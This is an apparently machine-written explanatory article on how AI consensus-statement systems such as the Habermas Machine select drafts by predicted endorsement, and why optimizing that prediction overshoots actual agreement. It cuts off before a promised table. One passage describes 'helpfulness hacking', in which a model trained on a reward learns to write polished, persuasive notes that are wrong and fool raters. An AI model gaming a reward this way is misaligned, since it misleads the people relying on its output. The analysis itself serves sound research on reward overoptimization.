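# Overoptimizing predicted endorsement in AI-written consensus statements

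## How AI systems write consensus statements and learn to predict who will endorse them

An AI consensus-writing system takes a group's written opinions and produces a short text that all its members should be able to endorse. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built the best-known examples, one in 2022 and a successor, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. Each contains two language models. The *statement generator* reads a question and the group's opinions and drafts candidate statements. The *endorsement predictor* estimates how strongly a person who wrote a given opinion would agree with a given draft, and the system shows people the draft with the best predictions. Because those predictions contain errors, a system that searches hard enough for high-scoring drafts tends to find ones whose scores are too high. Predicted agreement then keeps climbing while the agreement of real people levels off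 or drops, which researchers call *overoptimization*.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) includes an example, picked at random from its divisive questions, about whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. A third was mostly content with the current limits and liked the reduced ones around schools and parks. From these opinions, the generator wrote a statement that called current limits appropriate, asked for stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, and recommended teaching people how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

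The statement is a decent but lopsided compromise. It includes the reasons given by the participant who wanted lower limits but none of the policy they wanted, and it leaves out the wish to cut some 30 mph limits. The system has to predict whether these three people would endorse the statement before anyone sees it, and it uses that prediction to choose which statement to show them.

### The 2022 pipeline

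The following account of how the two systems work uses direct evidence from the teams that built them and from ratings by the people whose opinions were given to the systems. The 2022 system worked like this.

1. Four or five British participants each had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The researchers sometimes silently left out one or two of these opinions, so that the models would learn to cope with different numbers of them.
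2. The generator, a version of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, received a prompt about a citizens' jury, followed by the question and the opinions, and wrote 16 candidate statements. The opinions went in a new random order each time, which made the candidates more varied.
3. The predictor took in the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and put out a number. It never saw the other members' opinions. Five people and 16 candidates make 80 such predictions.
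4. An *aggregation rule* turned the five numbers for each candidate into one score for the group.
5. The candidate with the highest group score won.
6. Participants rated the winner, mixed in with statements from other batches or models, on two 7-point scales. One ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the other from terrible to excellent writing quality. They rated everything twice, so that the researchers could discard people whose answers wandered.

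Up to the selection, the system deals only in *predicted endorsement*. The ratings at the end are the first measurement of *actual endorsement*.

The predictor is a kind of *reward model*, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines as a language model adapted to take in a pair of texts and produce a single number. Bakker and colleagues made theirs from another copy of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, with one extra layer to output the score. They trained it on comparisons. Each participant rated six statements, which gives up to 15 pairs, and the model learned to predict which statement in a pair the participant had rated higher. In the usual form of this method, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person with opinion $o$ prefers statement $a$ to statement $b$ depends on the difference between their scores $r$:

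$$P(a \succ b \mid o) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(o,a)-r(o,b))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only differences between scores for the same person enter the formula. Adding 10 to every score for one participant would change none of the predictions, so this training doesn't guarantee that a score of 3 means the same for two different people. Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that scores were comparable between people. This assumption is fairly harmless when candidates are ranked by their average score, because a constant added to one person's scores raises every candidate's average equally, but such a constant can change the winner under a rule based on the least satisfied member's score.

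They drew their aggregation rules from welfare economics, which has a whole family of formulas for turning individual utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$ into one figure for the group:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At $\alpha=0$ the formula gives the ordinary mean, the "utilitarian" rule used in the main experiments. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which low scores pull down more. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes the score of the least satisfied person, a rule labeled "Rawlsian" in the paper, after the philosopher John Rawls.

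In another of the paper's cases, four participants discussed whether to ban smoking in the home and then rated statements from several versions of the system. The system would have had only predicted ratings, not these real ones, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Statement | Ratings | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system: ban smoking in public places but not in the home | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 3 |
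| Same generator, no selection: ban it in the home if children are present | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Chinchilla with a few examples in its prompt: ban it in the home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2 |

Every rule picks the same winner here, which seems to be common. Bakker and colleagues compared the rules in a separate experiment and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement. They guess that the utilitarian rule was already raising agreement among the least satisfied members, which left the other rules little to improve.

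The team went through the training loop twice. People rated a batch of statements, the team retrained both models on the ratings, and the improved models wrote and selected the next batch for new participants. The generator learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means it was trained to reproduce example texts, in this case its own earlier statements that people had rated as well written. (The paper's main text gives the cutoff as an average quality rating of 6, but the appendix gives 5 for the training examples, after trials with several cutoffs, and 6 for the examples used to check progress.) The team didn't filter by agreement ratings because it wanted the generator to keep producing a range of stances for the predictor to choose between.

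### What the Habermas Machine changed

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, kept the two-model design but changed much of the rest. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. The generator was still a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, fine-tuned on statements that people had rated highly for quality. The predictor was smaller than before, at 1.4 billion parameters, and they trained it on participants' rankings of statements, which they converted into pairs for a Bradley-Terry model. The paper calls the predictor a "personalized" reward model, meaning that the same model serves everyone but takes each person's opinion as input.

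The larger change was in how the scores are aggregated. The Habermas Machine uses only the order of each participant's predicted scores, which gives a predicted ranking of the candidate statements. It then holds a simulated election by the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time by counting how many participants are predicted to prefer each. The method also follows indirect chains, in which A beats B and B beats C, and rates each chain by its weakest link. A candidate wins if its strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

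The Schulze method has two advantages even for a group of five. First, it handles near-copies, which 16 drafts from a single model usually include. Under simple plurality voting, near-copies split their supporters' votes and a less popular draft can win, whereas the Schulze method is immune to such "clones". Second, it uses rankings, which avoid weighing the strength of one person's preference directly against another's. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls that comparison questionable and warns that the older approach may reward participants who exaggerate. However, rankings don't distinguish mild dislike from fury.

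The Habermas Machine also collected human feedback partway through the process. Participants ranked several statements and wrote critiques of the winner, which the generator used to produce a new set of revised statements. In three cohorts, between 64% and 68% of final choices favoured the revised statement over the original. Because people might prefer a text they have worked on, the team ran a control in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new statements came from a model that had not seen them. Groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that did not. The critiques gave the system information that the predictor did not have in the first round.

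Descriptions of these systems give different numbers of candidates, mostly because they count different things. Both research papers report 16 per selection. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues also mentions 32, but only as an example of how many a generator might propose. Four is the number of finished statements. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the system ran its 16-candidate election four times and showed the four winners to participants, who then voted on them. That comes to 64 drafts per round, but each statement shown was selected from only 16, using the predictor.

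### Selecting drafts and training on the score

Both systems use the predictor to choose among finished drafts. This is *best-of-n selection*: generate $n$ candidates and keep the one with the highest predicted endorsement. For a group with opinions $o_1,\dots,o_m$ and an aggregation rule $W$,

$$s^{*} = \underset{s\,\in\,\{s_1,\dots,s_n\}}{\arg\max}\; W\big(r(o_1,s),\dots,r(o_m,s)\big)$$

With Schulze voting, the election winner replaces the maximum. The design is also used outside deliberation experiments. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, a system for Community Notes, the programme in which users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. A language model reads the existing notes on a post and writes several new ones. A second model estimates how likely a simulated jury of diverse raters is to find each new note helpful, and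 the system puts forward the one with the highest score.

An alternative is *reinforcement learning from a reward model*. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, explains reinforcement learning as training a model to produce answers that earn higher rewards. Asking people to rate every answer would take too long, so a reward model trained on a smaller number of human judgments supplies the rewards. For consensus statements, the generator would write a statement, the predictor would score it for each member, and the aggregation rule would combine the scores into one reward. The training algorithm would then adjust the generator's weights to make high-reward statements more probable and low-reward ones less probable, and repeat the process many thousands of times.

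DeepMind did not train the generator on the predictor's score in either system. In a footnote, Bakker and colleagues cite earlier work in which reranking a model's outputs did as well as reinforcement learning, or better. They also liked that selection lets an operator switch between rules, such as from favoring the highest mean score to favoring the least satisfied member, whereas training builds one rule into the generator's weights. The paper does compare its fine-tuning loop to expert iteration, a reinforcement-learning method that alternates between filtering a model's outputs and training on those that pass. The filter was human quality ratings rather than the predictor's score. But in the second round, people rated statements that the predictor had already selected, so the predictor may have slightly influenced the generator.

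The practical difference lies in how far each method can move the output away from what the generator would have written anyway. The standard measure of that distance is *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler). Call the generator before any optimization against the predictor the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the optimized version $\pi$. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right]$$

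This quantity is the average, over the statements the optimized generator now writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each statement's new probability to its old one. It is measured in nats. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and $\ln 2$, about 0.7 nats, if every statement the generator now writes has become twice as probable.

Best-of-n selection limits the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model would write some peculiar statement once in a thousand tries. With 16 candidates, that statement appears at most about 16 times in a thousand, so it cannot be selected more often than that, however high its score. No statement becomes more than 16 times as probable, so the KL divergence cannot exceed $\ln 16$, about 2.8 nats. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. It can train the generator to always write a statement that the reference model would produce once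 in a billion tries, a divergence of about 21 nats. If the predictor overrates statements this far from the reference model, where participants rated nothing similar, reinforcement learning can train the generator to keep writing them. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, which reduces the generator's reward as it moves further from the reference model.

The underlying problem is *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure a target. Predicted endorsement tracks actual endorsement among ordinary statements because the predictor was trained on people's ratings of such statements, but optimizing for the prediction changes which statements the system produces. Overoptimization is optimization past the point where actual endorsement stops rising, while predicted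 endorsement continues to rise. A rise in predicted endorsement is not, by itself, evidence that actual endorsement has risen, since the best score among 100 drafts can never be lower than the best among the first 16. Neither DeepMind system trained its generator against the predictor's score, so experiments with them don't show what would happen if somebody did. Most of the evidence on that comes from other language-model tasks.

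### Two gaps

A statement that scores well can fail in two ways. First, predicted endorsement can differ from actual endorsement. The predictor might give "somewhat agree" as the response of the participant who wanted lower speed limits to a statement that current limits are appropriate, when the participant actually disagrees. Asking them will expose the error. Second, the prediction can be correct but the statement not worth endorsing. The participant might somewhat agree because the text is reasonable in tone and mentions fuel and pollution, even though it omits the one thing they asked for.

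Predicted endorsement can differ widely from actual endorsement even before any optimization. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used data from 42 people who had written an opinion on abortion and rated five other statements about it from 1 to 5. It tested whether a language model's scores put the five statements in the same order as each person's ratings. The correlation rose as the model saw more of the person's opinion, but remained "somewhat low" even with the full text. The test used a general model with a prompt, and a predictor trained for the task should do better. Still, the result suggests that a paragraph of opinion may reveal little about what its writer will endorse.

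The gap between endorsement and worth is harder to measure, since it depends on what a consensus statement is for. In one example from Bakker and colleagues, five people discussed whether the government should subsidize house prices, and one of them flatly opposed it. The full system's winning statement opens with "We believe" and then reproduces another participant's opinion almost word for word, including the first-person remark "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". Even if all five had given it a 6, it would still be one person's view presented as the group's. Bakker and colleagues warn that a consensus text could misrepresent the minority or contain falsehoods. Tessler and colleagues say much the same of the Habermas Machine, which has no means of checking facts and so can turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement that everyone endorses.

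Some critics doubt that endorsement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas, after whom Tessler and colleagues' system is named, never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. Drawing on several critics, the paper also calls for participants to be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them. Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer: people may endorse a statement, including one that records where they still disagree, as the fair outcome of a process without sharing every view in it. There is also some evidence that their statements were more than agreeable. Outside raters, 155 in all, found them clearer and more informative than statements by human mediators, though no better at including the minority view. The mediators were other participants with some training and a cash incentive, so doing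 better than them is a modest achievement. The result also comes from small groups, with statements selected from 16 drafts. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

The closest thing to a published plan for stronger optimization is in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose training a reward model to predict how different types of user would rate a note, combining the predictions into a score for broad appeal, and using that score as the reward for reinforcement learning. They have not tested this, and they expect that a naive version would quickly settle on a safe, bland style. They also worry about "helpfulness hacking", in which the model learns to write polished, persuasive notes that are wrong. Such notes can fool the raters themselves, so the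 reward model can correctly predict that raters will find a note helpful even when the note is wrong.

A better predictor solves only part of the problem. If the predictor were perfect, predicted endorsement would equal actual endorsement, so Goodhart's law would not apply between them, and an operator could search through a million drafts without any risk of overoptimization in the sense used here. But the search would still return whatever text the group most readily agrees to, and a perfect predictor would find that text faster even if it were a platitude or a flattering error.

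## Building the endorsement predictor and testing it before use

Real predictors are far from perfect, and an operator needs to know how inaccurate they are before using their scores to choose statements. The direct evidence comes from DeepMind's two systems and a 2025 study of opinion summaries, a closely related task. None of these covers every kind of error that matters, so several of the checks an operator needs are inferences from the researchers' findings.

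### From ratings to training pairs

Of the 15 pairs that six rated statements can supply, Bakker and colleagues discarded every pair with ratings one point apart or less. Suppose someone gives agreement ratings of 6, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 2. The two 6s don't form a training example, and neither do a 6 and the 5. Ten pairs survive. (The paper's main text mentions only the removal of ties. The appendix gives the stricter rule and the reason for it: training went faster and the predictor became more accurate, even on test pairs that included one-point differences.)

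The team also excluded participants whose repeated ratings were inconsistent. It measured each person's consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the answers are identical both times and around 0 when they match no more often than chance. In early batches, participants fell into a consistent group and an erratic group, separated at a kappa of about 0.6. The team used that value as the cutoff, which removed 496 of the 1,524 people who had supplied training data, about a third.

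This left 10,434 training pairs, 6,639 from the first round and 3,795 from the second. That is about ten pairs per remaining rater, although a person who rated six statements on each of four questions could supply up to 60. A fifth of the questions were set aside for validation, and most of the other missing pairs presumably had similar ratings.

The predictor then learned by minimizing the *cross-entropy loss*. If $a_i$ is the statement that the person with opinion $o_i$ rated higher and $b_i$ the one they rated lower, the loss over $N$ pairs is

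$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(a_i \succ b_i \mid o_i)$$

Here $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person made. If the predictor scores the preferred statement 2 points higher, the pair adds about 0.13 to the sum. If it scores that statement 2 points lower, the pair adds about 2.13, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings were, so a 7 against a 1 counts the same as a 5 against a 3.

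Ten thousand pairs contain much less information than ten thousand separate judgments would. If the person in the example misread one of the statements they rated 2, that mistake affects four of their ten pairs. Pairs also share a rater, a question and often a statement that other members of the group rated too. Bakker and colleagues found that the predictor began to overfit before it had gone through all the pairs once, because most of the statements had already appeared several times. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) treats the same issue mathematically and finds that how well such a model learns depends on the number of raters as well as the number of examples. An operator with a fixed budget should therefore favour having more people each rate fewer statements. For the same reason, test data should consist of whole questions left out of training, rather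 than pairs drawn at random.

### How accurate the predictors have been

The usual measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the predictor gives the higher score to the statement the person preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. Bakker and colleagues compared their predictor with six crude rules. One chose the longer statement, and the others used various measures of shared words or phrases to choose the statement closer to the participant's opinion. The predictor beat all six after each round of training. The second round used 57% more pairs and raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The team stopped there because more data would have cost a lot for little gain. They trained each predictor only once, so the one-point improvement could be due to chance.

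For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues compared their small predictor with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general model that had no special training for the task. According to *habermas machine*, they had Gemini rank the candidates in two ways: by asking it outright, and by measuring how probable it found the words of each candidate after reading the participant's opinion. Both beat chance and both did significantly worse than the small predictor. (Word probability is an odd stand-in for endorsement, so the direct question is the fairer comparison.)

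Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) has a more recent comparison. It covers summaries of public opinion rather than consensus statements, but the prediction task is much the same. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, including tipping, tariffs and refugee policy, and had five language models write 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Two of these resemble endorsement. *Representativeness* is how well the summary reflects the rater's own view, and *policy approval* is whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it.

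General-purpose models with the same instructions as the human raters did badly. Their ratings never had a correlation above 0.4 with people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The team then trained DeliberationJudge, a small model built on the text encoder DeBERTa, to predict the ratings themselves rather than choices between pairs. (They used a Huber loss, which normally limits the influence of wild ratings by penalizing large errors less steeply. Here it can't have done so, because it treats only errors above 1 as large and every score lay between 0 and 1. In effect they used ordinary squared error.) These are the rank correlations with human ratings:

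| Predictor | Representativeness, original topics | Representativeness, new topics | Policy approval, original topics | Policy approval, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the same ratings | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, five examples in its prompt | 0.37 | not tested | 0.27 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five examples in its prompt | 0.31 | not tested | 0.31 | not tested |

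DeliberationJudge outperforms the prompted models on the original topics, but its lead is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers split the ratings at random into training and test sets. Because each summary had six raters, nearly every summary in the test set also appeared in training with other people's ratings, so the model could learn that a particular summary was popular. On two new topics, school phone bans and flexible work, its correlations fall below those GPT-5 achieved on the original topics. The prompted models might have done worse on new topics too, but five examples give a model much less to overfit. It isn't clear that the small trained model would predict better for an operator who asks a new question every week.

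Prompted models look better in *Generative Social Choice* (2025), which used votes from Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's short statements. For 84% of the 51 users, a prompted model gave higher average scores to the statements they had voted for than to those they had voted against. This test is easier because averaging over several votes cancels some of the noise, and statements that people vote for and against differ far more than 16 drafts of one compromise. A second prompt also reached 84%, but the difference between a user's two average scores under one prompt had almost no correlation (0.13) with the difference under the other. *Generative Social Choice* interprets this as evidence that the two prompts work independently. It may also mean that the size of the difference carries little information about the user.

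A prompted model may also rely on its own assumptions about what people think. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public platform where AI agents write opinions and rank consensus statements for absent users. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649), though only 33 opinions were based on interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. A predictor that did the same would score statements for a typical person instead of the person whose opinion it was given.

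The ratings used to test the predictor have to come from people. Recent work on other tasks suggests that testing it against another language model or simulated participants would hide errors, because models can share the same mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that diagnosed students' mistakes in maths tutoring agreed with each other more than with the human reference labels, and a majority vote among them did no better than the best single model. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of real people in 100 group discussions of a logic puzzle. In the more closely matched comparisons, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 agents from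 the survey records of a South Korean poll on nuclear reactors, and they reproduced neither the panel's opening opinions nor its later shifts.

### Where the errors come from

A single accuracy figure combines errors with different causes. An operator can separate many of these errors by cause before optimization starts, using held-out ratings and a few small experiments.

**Random noise.** People misread, click the wrong option or have no settled view, and no predictor can anticipate that. Prolific, a company that supplies human data for research, found that its models of people's choices between AI assistants stalled at about 66% accuracy almost regardless of design. Repeated ratings give a rough idea of where the ceiling lies. Suppose people put two statements in the same order on both passes with frequency $c$. If each pass independently matches the person's settled preference with probability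 $p$, then $c = p^2+(1-p)^2$, and so

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

With $c=0.8$, a perfect predictor of settled preferences would score about 89%, not 80%. The formula overestimates this score because people remember their first answers and some pairs are closer calls than others. Still, a predictor that scores 70% would have a lot of room to improve.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, also suggests scoring the model and one held-out human rater against the same pooled answer from the other raters, and reporting the results separately for items on which people agree and disagree. This method doesn't carry over directly to endorsement, because two people who disagree about a statement can both be right about themselves. The operator could instead ask other people to read a participant's opinion and guess that participant's ratings. If they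 guess no better than the predictor, the opinion probably doesn't contain enough information for a bigger model to do better.

**Shared tastes for length and polish.** A predictor can be fairly accurate by learning what most readers like and ignoring the participant's opinion. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, and Tessler and colleagues found that length affected rankings, endorsement and quality ratings, though people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after a correction for length. A predictor that learns this taste will be right about ordinary statements, but it can go wrong if it extends the trend to lengths that nobody has rated. One test is to give the predictor a different participant's opinion on the same question and measure accuracy again. Any accuracy that remains comes from tastes or views that people share. The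 operator can also measure accuracy on pairs of nearly equal length, and add a sentence of padding to some statements to check whether their scores rise.

**Agreement ratings may partly measure writing quality.** This error is in the ratings themselves. Bakker and colleagues told participants to rate the quality of the writing regardless of whether they agreed with it, but the menus for both ratings were on the same screen, and the team admits that people may have used quality as a proxy for agreement. That would give extra influence to participants who write with confidence. The two ratings measure partly different things, since leaving out a member's opinion lowered that member's agreement rating but barely changed their quality rating. But agreement ratings could pass that test and still depend a good deal on how well the statement was written.

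Pairwise accuracy can't expose this, because a predictor that perfectly reproduces contaminated ratings gets a perfect score. The operator can test for it with a small experiment, writing a plain and a polished version of the same position and showing them to different people. If the polished version gets more agreement, the ratings are contaminated. If the predicted ratings for the two versions differ by more than people's actual ratings do, the predictor has added its own error. Another check needs no new data. Before writing their opinions, Bakker and colleagues' participants rated a one-line position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." Someone who strongly disagrees with that line and then agrees with an eloquent paragraph recommending the same thing has either changed their mind or rewarded the prose, so such cases are worth reading by hand.

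The predictor may be less accurate for some people than for others. It in effect casts each member's vote, so Tessler and colleagues argued in 2026 that it should be equally accurate for everyone. They note that people over 65 were under-represented in the Habermas Machine's training data and that language models may misjudge people who write in non-standard English. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), who had models simulate individual raters of AI answers, found that people who diverge from the consensus are harder to predict. This is a problem for a system meant to find common ground with them. An overall accuracy figure can hide these differences. If accuracy is 72% for nine-tenths of participants and 52%, close to guessing, for the rest, the average is still 70%.

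The test breaks down the predictor's accuracy by age, first language and position on the question. It requires many people from small groups, because with 100 pairs the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and it is larger if some pairs share raters.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* shows how hard these gaps are to interpret without human ratings. The researchers asked 1,000 people on each of two topics whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeliberationJudge rated summaries as less representative for those who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. An automatic search for unusual opinions on the same topics found gaps of 0.03 and 0.04, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by at most 0.002. The paper concludes that language models under-represent minority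 views in their summaries, which is plausible, but the scores are predictions. A judge trained on few unusual opinions might underrate summaries for the people who hold them. The comparison with random groups can't rule that out, but ratings from those people would show whether it happened.

**Statements unlike any in training.** DeliberationJudge's drop in performance on new topics is the clearest example, and its ten training questions were probably too few. Bakker and colleagues had a pool of 2,320. They also kept 302 questions from 14 topics out of training, and on those questions people preferred the full system's statements over the alternatives by about the same margin as on familiar topics. Holding out whole topics tests how well a system handles unfamiliar subjects. To test the predictor on unfamiliar writing, an operator can train it on statements from one generator and measure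 its accuracy on another's. A simpler check is to score a well-written statement that answers a different question. If that statement scores high, the predictor needs training on ratings of more unusual statements before anyone uses it to search hard for high-scoring ones.

### Testing the highest-scoring candidates

A predictor can pass all of these tests and still be poor at choosing among the drafts it scores highest, which is what it has to do in use. Bakker and colleagues tested accuracy on statements from four versions of their system. Two of these were only prompted models, and people preferred the full system to them more than 70% of the time. A predictor can get many such pairs right by recognizing weak writing, but in use it has to distinguish between drafts from a single generator.

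The predictor is also less reliable among the top drafts, even if its errors are no larger there, because their scores are close together. Suppose predicted and actual endorsement both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.7, which is higher than DeliberationJudge's for individual ratings. Among the top sixteenth of drafts by predicted score, the correlation falls to about 0.35, because most of the variation in predicted endorsement is gone while the errors remain. It could be even lower in practice, since selection favors drafts that the predictor overrates. The training data don't help much either, because dropping pairs that are one point apart removes many of the close comparisons that selection depends on.

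Participants agreed more with the statement the predictor picked out of 16 than with a single unselected draft from the same generator. The advantage was modest, as the selected statement won roughly 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. This is some evidence that the predictor could find a better-than-average draft, but it doesn't establish that the predictor could tell the best draft from the fourth best.

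A direct test would go like this.

1. Recruit new groups, give them questions from outside the training set and collect their opinions.
2. Generate 64 drafts for each group and score them all.
3. Take three drafts at random from the top eight and three from the other 56.
4. Show each participant the six statements in random order, without scores, and collect agreement ratings twice.
5. Calculate pairwise accuracy separately for the top three and the other three. Keep the one-point differences and report how many pairs are ties.
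6. Convert the scores into expected ratings, using a curve fitted to earlier ratings of ordinary statements, and compare them with the actual ratings in each set.

If accuracy is 70% among the lower drafts and near 50% among the top ones, the predictor can reject bad drafts but can't choose between good ones, and the operator might as well pick at random from the top eight. If the top drafts fall further short of their expected ratings than the others, the predictor is inflating the scores that matter most. The test isn't very expensive. Bakker and colleagues spent about £46,000 on 3,211 participants, or £14 each, so 100 groups of five would cost around £7,000 at 2022 rates. At four questions per group, that would provide 400 sets of drafts. The result holds only for the amount of search tested. A predictor that works on the best of 64 drafts may fail on the best of 10,000, or on statements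 from a generator trained to raise its score.

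## Why the selected statement tends to be less popular than predicted

Choosing the draft with the highest predicted endorsement favors drafts that the predictor overrates as well as drafts that people will like, so the winner's score tends to be too high even if the predictor's errors average zero across all drafts. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this holds for decisions in general. Someone who takes estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. The reasons to expect this with consensus statements come from arithmetic and from experiments on other language-model tasks.

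### The gap in its simplest form

Suppose one person's predicted endorsement of a draft, $P$, equals their actual endorsement, $A$, plus an independent error, $E$. Both $A$ and $E$ follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero is the person's average actual endorsement across drafts on the question, and one unit is the standard deviation of that endorsement. For example, one unit might be half a point on a 7-point scale.

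The expected result of best-of-16 selection then follows in four steps.

1. The variances of independent quantities add, so predicted endorsement has variance 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.
2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77 on average. The winner's predicted endorsement therefore averages $1.77 \times 1.41$, or about 2.50.
3. Half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between drafts and half from error. Among drafts with a score of $p$, actual endorsement averages

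$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid P=p] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\;p = \frac{p}{2}$$

4. The winner's actual endorsement therefore averages 1.25. The other 1.25 is error.

The same steps work for any number of drafts. The last column gives the gain from a perfect predictor, which is the most any method of choosing among $n$ drafts could achieve.

| Candidates ($n$) | Gain in predicted endorsement | Gain in actual endorsement | Actual gain with a perfect predictor |
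|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 2.07 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Each additional candidate helps less than the one before. Doubling the candidates from 16 to 32 adds only 0.21 to actual endorsement. The last column never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which grows very slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard bound in its analysis of best-of-n selection.

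Actual endorsement of the selected statement keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, even though it falls further short of the prediction, by 1.25 at 16 candidates and 2.29 at 1,000. So an auditor who finds that selected statements get lower ratings than predicted hasn't yet found overoptimization. The auditor would also have to compare them with statements chosen by a weaker search or without any search.

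In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make the same point with the formula in step 3. They trained reward models to imitate a larger *gold reward model*, which stood in for human judgment. They note that if independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the predicted score. In their experiments the gold score eventually fell, so there must have been another problem.

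Measurements on other tasks suggest that the simple normal model predicts the size of the gap fairly well. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models write four new versions of their own instructions at a time, picked the best on a small set of test items, and then scored all four on separate items. With 16 test items, the winner's real advantage over the average version was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. Across nine settings and several sizes of test set, the normal model predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points.

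Chance can account for all of an apparent gain. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments about different groups of people. The best prompt seemed to raise accuracy for the worst-served group by 1.9 percentage points, but if all 36 prompts had been equally good, the top scorer would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average by chance.

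The errors in both studies came from small test sets, so more test items would have reduced them. But an endorsement predictor repeats its error when it scores the same draft again, and only new ratings from people can reveal that error.

An operator who knows that half the variance is error can easily correct for this gap by halving every score, which makes the forecast right on average. Hu and Tang tried a version of this with 16 test items, and it brought the winners' average measured advantage to within 0.6 points of the true one, compared with 5 points before. However, halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the system still picks the same draft. The operator only gets a more accurate idea of how people will receive it.

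### Averaging over a group of five

A group score combines several predictions, and averaging removes some of the error. How much it removes depends on whether the predictor makes the same mistake for everyone. If each person's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$, the error in the average of $k$ predictions has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

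Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. For five people and $\sigma^2=1$, the variance is 0.2 if the errors are independent and 0.6 if half of $\sigma^2$ is shared. The table gives the results of choosing the draft with the highest predicted endorsement out of 16, assuming that the group's average actual endorsement has a variance of 1 across drafts.

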